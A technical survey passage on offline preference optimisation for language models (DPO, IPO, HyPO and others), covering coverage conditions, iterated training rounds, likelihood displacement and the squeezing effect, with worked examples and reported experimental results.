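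Where the two measures agree best, the KL divergence is about ten times larger than the squared penalty but no more variable in proportion. Tang and colleagues describe it as varying ten times as much, but the ranges they give, roughly 0.3 to 30 for the KL divergence and 0.03 to 3 for the penalty, each cover a factor of 100. Their broader conclusion still holds that offline losses can limit the KL divergence indirectly, and that this works best while the policy stays near the reference.

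### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask what a dataset must contain for an offline loss to guarantee a good policy. They use a condition from reinforcement learning called global coverage. It holds if there is a constant C such that, for every possible policy π, every prompt and every response,

π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ≤ C.

The data is assumed to come from the reference policy, so μ = π_ref. The condition then requires the reference policy to give every response a probability of at least 1/C, because for each response there is a policy that produces it with probability 1.

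They prove that DPO can fail completely without this condition, even when annotators disagree and all true rewards are finite. This failure is therefore separate from DPO's infinite margins on unanimous pairs. Their proof uses three responses, of which the reference can produce only two. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for those two are both too low by the same small amount ε. The margin between them is exactly right, but each gets only e^(−ε/β) times its correct probability, and the remainder goes to the third response. With an error of 0.1, the third response receives 10% of the probability at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. The reference never produces that response, so the KL divergence is infinite.

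Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO that holds even if the policy minimises the loss exactly with unlimited data. They expect other offline losses to fail the same way.

Under global coverage, if DPO's implicit rewards have a mean squared error of ε on responses from the reference model, its shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of order C√ε, where C is the coverage constant. A language model technically satisfies global coverage because it gives every string a positive probability, but C is then enormous. If some response has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, C must be at least 10²⁰, and the bound is useful only if ε is far below 10⁻⁴⁰.

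RLHF needs less because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. Suppose the learned rewards lie between −R and R. The RLHF optimum must score at least as well on its own objective as the reference does, and the reference has no KL cost. The KL cost of the optimum therefore cannot exceed its gain in reward:

β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≤ 2R, so KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≤ 2R/β.

Coverage is then needed only for policies within that distance of the reference, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage. The bound on RLHF's shortfall has the same form as the bound for DPO, but its constant is never larger than C and may be much smaller.

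Even under this guarantee, the probability of one response can change greatly while the average divergence stays small. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence can be as large as 20, and a response that the policy produces half the time could then be about 10¹⁷ times as likely as under the reference. Song and colleagues therefore assume that the local constant is reasonably small. They also assume bounded rewards for RLHF but not for DPO, and justify this by the common practice of clipping or normalising a reward model's outputs. The theorem concerns the exact RLHF optimum, which a real reinforcement-learning run only approximates.

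Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels, so developers do not have to train a reward model, but they do have to generate text during training. Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
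|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO policy had moved more than one nat per token from the reference after a single epoch. HyPO also drifted less than DPO over five epochs. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat test, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO and to 8.09 with HyPO.

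These results support a penalty on the policy's own samples. But HyPO's win rates on summaries were lower than those other researchers had reported for PPO, so Song and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain the whole advantage of online methods. They suggest that explicit reward models may generalise better.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that some earlier results suggest that online reinforcement learning is important, while others find offline methods sufficient. Differences in coverage could explain part of this disagreement, because offline training is at less of a disadvantage when the stored responses already resemble those of the trained policy.

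### When unseen responses are not free to move

The coverage requirement is weaker if the policy's parameters link unseen responses to seen ones. Song and colleagues give an example of three responses with feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Each response's logit under the policy is a weighted sum of its features, and the reference policy is uniform. Annotators compare only the first two responses.

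Suppose annotators prefer (½, ½) to (1, 0), and IPO sets a margin of 1 between them. The difference in features between (0, 1) and (½, ½) is the same as between (½, ½) and (1, 0), so (0, 1) must also have a margin of 1 over (½, ½). The data now determine the whole policy, which gives probabilities of 0.09 to (1, 0), 0.24 to (½, ½) and 0.67 to (0, 1), even though nobody judged (0, 1).

This is good only if the true rewards follow the same line, in which case the policy has correctly found a response better than any in the data. Song and colleagues use the example to show that DPO can do this. However, the reward weights they print, (10, 1), make the unseen response the worst of the three. Their argument works if the weights are swapped.

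One simulation used 100 responses and 16 features, with 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the 250 responses that were never compared, regardless of their quality.

The second result is puzzling because, with a uniform reference and a separate logit for each response, plain gradient descent leaves the unseen logits unchanged and lowers the unseen probabilities, as in the three-response example at the start of this section. The simulation probably used a different optimiser or starting point. The theoretical point does not depend on the simulation, because without shared features the comparisons contain no information about which unseen responses are good.

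### How sampling changes IPO's optimum

IPO's optimum depends on how often each response occurs in the data, even when the data include every response, because a response's win rate p(y ≻ μ) depends on the opponents drawn from μ. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study the consequences in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*.

How often each response is sampled can change which one IPO favours. Suppose a beats b and c with probability 51% each, while b beats c with probability 99%. A majority prefers a to each alternative, so a is the Condorcet winner. But if all three responses are equally common in the data, a has a win rate of 0.51 and b has 0.66, so IPO favours b. It favours a only when c makes up less than about 2% of the samples.

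Chen, He and colleagues prove that whenever a set of preferences has a Condorcet winner, some sampling distribution puts that winner first, but no single distribution does so for every possible set. Their construction samples preferred responses more often, which they consider realistic because a well-trained model tends to write good answers more often than a uniform sampler would.

Reversals of this kind cannot happen under strong transitivity, which requires that if a ranks above b and b above c, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition. When it holds, IPO preserves the ranking under any sampling distribution, but sampling still affects how concentrated the policy becomes.

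For example, suppose a beats b 70% of the time, and both almost always beat a long tail of poor answers. Since a and b do equally well against the tail, the difference between their win rates is 0.2 times the share of samples that are a or b. If that share is 10%, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.2, and IPO multiplies the reference policy's ratio of a's probability to b's by 1.2. If every sample is a or b, the margin is 2 and the factor is 7.4. DPO's optimal margin is about 8.5 in both cases, because under the Bradley-Terry model its optimum doesn't depend on how often each pair occurs.

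Chen, He and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Such a split between good answers and a tail of poor ones meets their conditions, so sampling higher-ranked responses more often widens IPO's margins among the good answers. A developer who replaces a weak model's responses with a stronger model's can therefore get a less varied policy without changing β.

### Repeated rounds

Many developers train in rounds. The latest policy writes new responses, annotators or a model compare them, and the next round of training uses the results. Developers may also replace the reference with a more recent policy. Chen, He and colleagues model this process by assuming that each round reaches IPO's exact optimum. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse), the policy after round t is

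log π_{t+1}(y) = α · log π_t(y) + (1 − α) · log π_ref(y) + p(y ≻ μ_t)/β + constant.

α sets how far the reference follows the current policy in each round, from 0, which keeps the reference fixed, to 1, which replaces it with the current policy. The samples come from μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0, where λ is the share from the current policy π_t and π_0 is a fixed source.

IPO lets the odds change by a factor of at most e^(1/β) in each round. With α = 1, these changes accumulate, so n rounds can multiply the odds by up to e^(n/β), which is about 22,000 for ten rounds at β = 1. Chen, He and colleagues prove that under a strict form of strong transitivity, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the best response, so IPO's bound on each round does not prevent a greedy policy in the long run.

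With α below 1, the bound survives in a weaker form. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t in the formula gives

log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = p(y ≻ μ)/( β(1 − α) ) + constant,

so a policy that has settled down looks like the result of a single round with β(1 − α) in place of β. At α = 0.9, a nominal β of 1 regularises only as strongly as 0.1. Chen, He and colleagues show that the best response's probability approaches 1 as λ/( β(1 − α) ) grows.

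They conclude that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent this, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. This is true for α = 1. For smaller α, the equation above still contains the original reference at full strength, and a developer can limit the concentration by raising β or lowering α.

Cyclic preferences produce a different problem. Take three responses in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, where each beats the next with probability ½ + d, and let π_ref and π_0 be uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, but Chen, He and colleagues prove that nearby policies oscillate around it without settling if

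α² + d²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

The process is unstable for any β below 0.17 when majorities are 80% (d = 0.3), the reference is fixed and all samples come from the current policy. At β = 0.1, taking half of the samples from the fixed source is enough to restore stability. At β = 0.5, the process is stable with a fixed reference but oscillates at α = 0.95.

For arbitrary preferences, they prove that the policy converges from any starting point if

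α + ( λ/(2β) ) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where P is the table of preference probabilities and the double bars denote its largest singular value after subtracting ½ from every entry. In the rock-paper-scissors case with α = 0 and λ = 1, this requires β above 0.26, somewhat more than the 0.17 needed for stability near the fixed point. For large sets of responses the condition can be very strict, because the singular value can grow in proportion to the number of responses.

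An equilibrium exists despite the oscillation. With α = 0 and λ = 1, the fixed point is the Nash equilibrium that Calandriello and colleagues identify as the solution of online IPO. Solving each round completely makes the policy overshoot it. In the example at β = 0.1, a policy near the equilibrium would converge if each round moved its logits less than halfway to the new solution. Online IPO takes many small gradient steps, so it is less likely to overshoot than a method that takes a few large rounds.

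Calandriello and colleagues also propose a variant, IPO-MD, that samples responses from a mixture of the current policy and the reference. They adapt the idea from Nash-MD, an algorithm that finds such equilibria by mirror descent, which here means updating log-probabilities in steps. Nash-MD compares the policy's responses with those from a mixture of the policy and the reference, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. Chen, He and colleagues use λ for this kind of mixing, but their formula averages probabilities, while Nash-MD averages log-probabilities.

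The theory was tested on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. Each table covers four responses to one prompt. For every pair, a quality was chosen at random, and a sigmoid converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The formula was then applied for 3,000 rounds, starting from a uniform policy.

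On the cyclic tables, the average size of the oscillations grew with α and λ/β, though it varied widely between tables. On the strongly transitive ones, raising either quantity drove the policy's entropy close to zero, putting nearly all the probability on one response. These experiments check the formula on realistic preferences but did not involve training a language model. The cycles also arise partly from choosing a random quality for each pair, so the tables cannot show how often human preferences form cycles. Chen, He and colleagues report similar behaviour for repeated rounds of DPO.

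## How training moves the chosen and rejected responses

The margin grows whenever the rejected response loses more log-probability than the chosen one, so it can grow while both become less likely. This is common in DPO training, and researchers call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Because probabilities sum to one, other responses gain the probability these two lose. Whether the policy improves or becomes greedy depends on which responses gain that probability.

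### The push from each pair

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the two responses only through the margin ρ, so a gradient step pushes the responses' log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal weight. This weight is βσ(−βρ) for DPO and 1/β − 2ρ for IPO (in the version of the loss without the extra factor of β). At β = 0.1 the weights are as follows.

| Margin ρ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 |
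| 5 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.027 | −10 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −90 |

The difference in scale between the columns matters little, because developers tune the learning rate and Adam rescales gradients. The sign matters more, because IPO lowers the chosen response's probability and raises the rejected one's once the margin between them passes its target of 5. If the chosen response's probability falls late in an IPO run, the loss may only be correcting an overshoot.

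Neither weight depends on how likely the two responses are. At the start of training, a rejected response that the reference model almost never produces is pushed down as strongly as one it produces often.

### A single softmax over responses

Suppose again that each response has its own logit. The gradient of log π(y) with respect to the logits is e_y − π, where e_y is a vector with 1 in the position of y and 0 elsewhere, and π is the vector of all the probabilities. The margin is a difference of two such log-probabilities, so π cancels:

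∇ρ = (e_w − π) − (e_l − π) = e_w − e_l.

A step therefore raises the chosen logit by some amount d, lowers the rejected logit by d and leaves the rest alone. The chosen response's new probability is

π(y_w) / [ π(y_w) + e⁻ᵈ · π(all others) + e⁻²ᵈ · π(y_l) ].

The denominator is below 1 for any positive d, so training on a single pair always makes the chosen response more likely.

A language model has a separate softmax for each token context. If each context also had its own logits, training on a single pair would still make the chosen response more likely. The gradients from the two responses cancel over any opening tokens they share. At the first token that differs, the chosen token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls. After that, the contexts differ, so each receives a gradient from only one response. Training on a single pair can therefore lower the chosen response's probability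 only if contexts share parameters, so that the gradient from the rejected response also changes token probabilities along the chosen one.

### What shared parameters change

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate the effect of one DPO step on a network. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the network's weights, η the learning rate and c = βσ(−βρ). For a small step, their result amounts to

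change in log π(y_w) ≈ ηc · ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l ),

change in log π(y_l) ≈ ηc · ( g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² ).

The dot product g_w·g_l measures how much a change that raises the log-probability of one response also raises that of the other. The chosen response's log-probability falls when this product exceeds ‖g_w‖², which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. For example, if the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the dot product is 1.6. In units of ηc, the chosen log-probability then changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4, so the margin still grows by 1.8.

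In general, the margin grows by ηc · ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. Jian and colleagues also state this guarantee for plain probabilities, where the chosen response never loses more probability than the rejected one, but that version can fail. If the chosen response in the example starts out ten times as likely as the rejected one, it loses 2.5 times as much probability.

During DPO training of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open chat model, the probability of the chosen responses rose slowly at first and then fell, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout. The term ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l went from positive to negative during training, as the formula requires when the chosen responses' probability rises and then falls.

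A simple example can reproduce the same rise and fall. Chen, Chen and colleagues mention in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". Suppose the policy has a single trainable weight, which multiplies a feature measuring how strongly each answer denies something: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Fixed offsets give the reference policy its probabilities. Training can widen the margin of "No" over "Never" only by reducing the weight, which favours "Yes" most.

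| Policy at the optimum | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| IPO, β = 10 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| IPO, β = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.0003 | below 0.00001 | 0.9997 |
| DPO, any β | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every IPO policy in the table has zero loss. IPO's finite target keeps the chosen response's probability from falling too far only if it stops training early enough, and at β = 0.1 it stops training far too late. In the limit, DPO converges to a greedy policy that always gives the opposite of the preferred answer.

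### Similar responses and lost refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) attributes likelihood displacement to pairs whose two responses have similar hidden embeddings. A hidden embedding is the vector that the network computes from the text so far and multiplies by an output matrix to get the next token's logits. The gradient for that matrix contains the hidden embeddings as factors, so responses with similar embeddings tend to have a large g_w·g_l.

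The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score has the same form as g_w·g_l − ‖g_w‖², but uses hidden embeddings summed over each response's tokens. It is the dot product of the chosen and rejected responses' sums, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score signals a risk that the chosen response's probability will fall. Computing the score requires the hidden embeddings but no training run.

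Razin and colleagues found that this score identifies the pairs in a dataset that contribute to displacement. They also showed that when developers train a model to refuse unsafe requests, displacement can shift probability from refusals to harmful answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe one case from that work, in which Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google, initially refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency but complied after DPO.

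Removing pairs with high length-normalised CHES scores prevented this loss of refusals. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues, filtering can work better than keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses, but they object that it also discards any useful information in the removed pairs. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the output layer and checks whether each change raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It then combines the yes-or-no results into an update direction. A change that widens the margin by lowering both probabilities fails this check, even though it would reduce the DPO loss.

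### The squeezing effect

In displacement, the chosen response loses probability. Ren (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which draws on joint work with Sutherland, identifies one place that probability goes. Pushing down an unlikely output concentrates probability on the output that was already most likely. Ren calls this the squeezing effect.

In this example, four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and a gradient step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the last one. The gradient of that log-probability with respect to the logits is e₄ − π, so the four logits change by +0.60, +0.25, +0.10 and −0.95. Each other token's logit rises by that token's probability. After renormalisation, only the first token's probability has increased. The table compares this update with two others of the same step size.

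| Update | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Push token 4 down | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Push token 1 down | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Push token 3 up and token 4 down | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

For a small step, another token gains only if its probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the probability of the token being pushed down. Here that threshold is 0.435 − 0.05 = 0.385, and only token 1 exceeds it. If token 1 is pushed down instead, the threshold is negative and every other token gains. Probability therefore spreads out when training lowers a likely response and tends to concentrate when it lowers an unlikely one.

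Repeating the update that lowers token 4's probability raises token 1's probability to 98% after five steps. The policy has become greedy even though nothing in the preference data favoured token 1. The gradient of log π does not shrink as token 4 becomes less likely, so only the weight the loss gives that gradient can slow the process.

The last row of the table shows no squeezing because the chosen and rejected tokens share a softmax, so the π terms cancel. In text, this happens only at the first token where the two responses differ. Every later token of the rejected response is pushed down on its own, which favours the most likely continuation at that point. Shared parameters can spread this shift to similar contexts in the chosen response. Squeezing can therefore cause displacement, because the chosen response is rarely the policy's most likely output.

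Ren's analysis splits the influence of one training example on another into the similarity between them, the effect of normalisation and the gap between prediction and target. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines how this gap changes during training. If r = π − e_y is the gap for a token y, a supervised step that raises the probability of y changes the gap to roughly (I − ηH)r, while a step that lowers it changes the gap to roughly (I + ηH)r. I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H = diag(π) − ππᵀ measures the curvature of the softmax. Supervised steps therefore shrink the gap, while steps that lower the probability of y widen it, fastest in the directions of highest curvature. To limit movement in those directions, the paper uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a nearby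 point where the loss is higher.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. A pair with an easy negative has a small loss, but the weight DPO gives its gradient is often still too large to suppress it. Offline datasets can contain many such pairs if another model wrote the rejected responses.

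### Measurements on a small model

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M for five epochs on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, with β = 0.1. Under DPO, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the most likely output rose by 5.85, as the squeezing effect predicts.

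Their remedy is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio. With a(y) again for the log-ratio of y, the loss becomes

−log σ( β · [ a(y_w) − gate · a(y_l) ] ), where gate = σ( 50 · (s − 0.10) ).

In the main version, s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response. The gate is close to 1 when the policy gives those tokens high probability and falls to about 0.007 as s approaches zero. Training treats the gate as a constant, so the policy cannot lower the loss by changing it. In another version, s is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, the threshold is 0.005, and the gate never falls below 0.44.

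Gating also makes the loss flatten later. Suppose a(y_w) = −2, a(y_l) = −20 and the gate is 0.5. DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, each with a weight of 0.014. The gated loss has an effective margin of 8 instead of 18, so it pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 0.031 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.016. In this case, the improvement comes from doubling the upward push, since the downward push is no weaker than DPO's.

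The next table gives average changes in log-probability for the main version of the gate. "Unrelated" covers answers to other prompts, shuffled words and similar text.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Gated DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |
| Gated IPO | 7.4 | +1.0 | −6.5 | −1.5 |

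IPO avoided most of the displacement but produced a much smaller margin. DPO with a larger β or earlier stopping might have done the same, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of IPO's loss. Gated DPO and IPO can be compared more directly because their margins are equal, and the chosen responses were about 2 nats higher under gated DPO. If the code sums log-probabilities as the paper's formula does, IPO's average margin is also above its target of 5, so on average its gradient on such pairs would already be lowering the chosen response's probability and raising the rejected one's.

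Two remedies that do not depend on the probability of each rejected response had little effect. With additional supervised training before DPO, which Ren and Sutherland had proposed, the chosen responses still fell by 12.2. With DPO-Shift, which scales the rejected term by the same factor for every pair, they fell by 10.6.

The fall in the likelihood of unrelated text is harder to interpret than the results in the other columns, although Mouiche and Bahi treat it as damage. A policy loses nothing useful when shuffled words become less likely. The fall would matter if it extended to good answers missing from the data, which the table does not measure separately.

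Displacement also varied greatly between models. On the same dataset, DPO lowered the chosen responses by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, a set of AI judgements, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses rose by 1.13 without gating. With gating, the chosen responses rose for all four models on both datasets.

The size of these effects is uncertain. In a separate test of the gate's threshold, with the same model and the same stated amount of training, DPO lowered the chosen responses by only 4.84, and gating at the default threshold raised them by 3.50. Evidence that gating improves the text itself is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, so a 60% win rate could easily arise by chance. The judges also had to choose the reply closer in meaning to a reference answer, and in one case the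 winner was a DPO reply that repeated the word "flat" more than fifty times.

### Whose responses the pairs contain

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) is named after three effects it attributes to DPO: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing them, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. The paper differentiates the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen response, π(y_w|x), and the rejected response, π(y_l|x). The rejected response's gradient divided by the chosen one's is −π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x), whose magnitude grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. In that limit, for β < 1, the gradient for the rejected response tends to infinity and the gradient for the chosen one tends to zero.

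This calculation explains less than it seems to, because training changes logits and weights, and the two gradients always have equal size with respect to log-probabilities. DPO's gradients are also balanced with respect to its implicit rewards, just as a reward model's are with respect to its rewards, although Yan and colleagues contrast the two methods on this point. The important difference is that response probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one always raises another, whereas a reward model can lower one response's reward without raising any other.

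The first experiment trained a small neural network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses were chosen for at least one prompt, four appeared only as rejected responses, and two appeared in no pair. The probabilities of the chosen responses rose at first, then fell over a long run as those of the unseen responses rose. The decline was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses all started at a probability of 0.12, and worse when either group started at 0.02, which imitates data from another source.

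Yan and colleagues then tested the same four combinations on mathematics problems with Baichuan2, a family of Chinese and English models. To get the model's own responses, they sampled eight answers per problem and had GPT-4 pick the best and worst. When the responses came from elsewhere, the chosen one was the dataset's official solution and the rejected one came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

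| Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model itself | Model itself | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| External | Model itself | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model itself | External | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| External | External | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs of the model's own responses worked best at both sizes, and their rejected responses lost probability most slowly. For the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO with external rejected responses gave worse results than no DPO, as squeezing would predict. The larger model's results fit that prediction less well, because fully external pairs came second. The sources also differ in more than probability, since GPT-4 selected the model's own pairs for a clear difference in quality, which may make them more instructive.

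Yan and colleagues also tried Flex-DPO, which uses separate values of β for the chosen and rejected log-ratios. Lowering the rejected value weakens the downward push on the rejected response relative to the upward push on the chosen one, much as a gate does, but equally for every pair. On the mathematics tests, Flex-DPO did better than DPO, IPO and SLiC. With the chosen value fixed at 0.1, however, the model's poems got worse when the rejected value fell below about 0.08, so some downward push is useful.

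In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) compare how often a response wins its comparisons with how often the policy's implicit rewards predict it will win. A training step raises the response if it wins more often than predicted and lowers it if it wins less often. If a response wins 60% of the time but the predicted rate is 70%, its probability should fall, even though annotators chose it in most of its pairs. Their theorem assumes each response can move independently, so it describes logits better than probabilities, which also depend on changes to every other response.

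In a language model, this prediction held for one training step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and other responses hardly changed, except for one similar in meaning to the chosen response, which also became more likely. After one step on the whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses from different pairs. The CHES score compares only the two responses in a pair, so it could miss this interference.

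They then replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with better ones. For each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model generated several candidates and a reward model selected the best. DPO on the improved pairs beat DPO on the original ones in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round, in which the newly trained model generated the candidates, the figure was 58.6%, though that model had also received more training.

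Their theory of repeated rounds suggests a cost. They study a policy that outputs a number from a bell curve, with a reward that falls with the squared distance from the right answer. Each round trains to the exact optimum and then uses the new policy as the reference. Starting from a variance σ₀², the variance after t rounds is

σ_t² = βσ₀² / ( β + 2tσ₀² ).

The average output approaches the right answer, but its variance tends to zero at any β. With σ₀² = 1, ten rounds reduce the variance to 0.048 at β = 1 and 0.005 at β = 0.1. Chen, He and colleagues found the same loss of variety for IPO when each round replaces the reference completely. Here, the policy becomes greedy without any likelihood displacement or squeezing.

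### When a falling chosen reward is harmless

Some fall in chosen rewards is a mathematical consequence of moving away from the reference. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference, the log-ratio a(y) is

E[ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −KL( π_ref ‖ π ),

which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument from this identity that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. The conclusion follows if the chosen responses are distributed like the reference's own output. That is roughly the case when developers first fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did when the original SFT model was unavailable. Such a reference already fits those responses about as well as it can, so almost any change reduces their average probability.

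When the reference generated both responses in each pair, the conclusion is weaker. The average log-ratio over chosen and rejected responses together is still −KL, and the average difference between them is the mean margin. Hence

average a(y_w) = ½ · E[ρ] − KL( π_ref ‖ π ).

This equation holds for new pairs from the same source, but not necessarily for the training pairs. Near the reference, the margin grows in proportion to the change in the policy, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that change. Chosen responses therefore tend to gain probability on average early in training if the margin is growing, and may lose it later.

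Chosen rewards can be negative even at the exact RLHF optimum. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and every pair of different responses is equally common.

| β | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Average a(y_w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −4.8 |

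The probability of the middle response falls at both values of β, although annotators usually prefer it to the worst one. The objective requires this, because the probability goes to a better response. At β = 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen responses falls by 4.8 nats on average, while the policy's expected reward rises from 1 to almost 2. The policy is also greedy, because β is so low.

A fall in the chosen response's probability is harmless if the probability moves to responses that are at least as good, including rewordings of the chosen one. It is harmful if the chosen response was among the best the policy could give and the probability moves to something worse, such as complying with a dangerous request instead of refusing it. The chosen reward falls in both cases, so developers have to sample from the policy and judge its responses to tell which has happened.

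DPO can make a wrong answer more likely even when the chosen reward rises. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to compute 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. As chosen responses, they used the five correct answers the model was most likely to give, and as rejected responses, five wrong ones. They left out the model's most likely answer, which must have been wrong, or it would have been among the five chosen. During DPO, the chosen answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as intended, but the wrong answer they had left out also gained probability.

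## Added terms that protect the chosen response

The simplest remedy for likelihood displacement is to add a loss term that depends only on the chosen response. Such a term can stop the likelihood of that response from falling, but some versions also push the policy towards giving that response every time.

### A likelihood term

The usual addition is the supervised loss on the chosen response:

L = −log σ(βρ) − α · log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|,

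where α is a weight and |y_w| is the number of tokens. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this loss to train Llama 2 70B Chat to reason step by step. For each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, they sampled 30 solutions from the model. They then formed ten pairs per problem, each with a solution that reached the right answer and one that did not, and trained with β = 0.1 and α = 1. They did the same with ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows test accuracy after one round.

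| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

In further rounds, the latest model generated new solutions and served as the reference model. Accuracy reached 81.6% on GSM8K after four rounds, and 86.7% on ARC-Challenge and 20.8% on MATH after three.

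On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, while adding the likelihood term raised it. SFT alone raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, which may explain why it also did worse. Preventing displacement cannot fully explain the gains, because on MATH the likelihood term still added 5.3 points even though plain DPO hardly changed the probability of the chosen solutions.

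The trained policy was not greedy. After four rounds on GSM8K, taking the most common answer among 32 samples raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.7%, which could not happen if the policy always gave the same answer. One likely reason is that most problems had several different correct solutions among their preference pairs, so the likelihood term spread probability over all of them.

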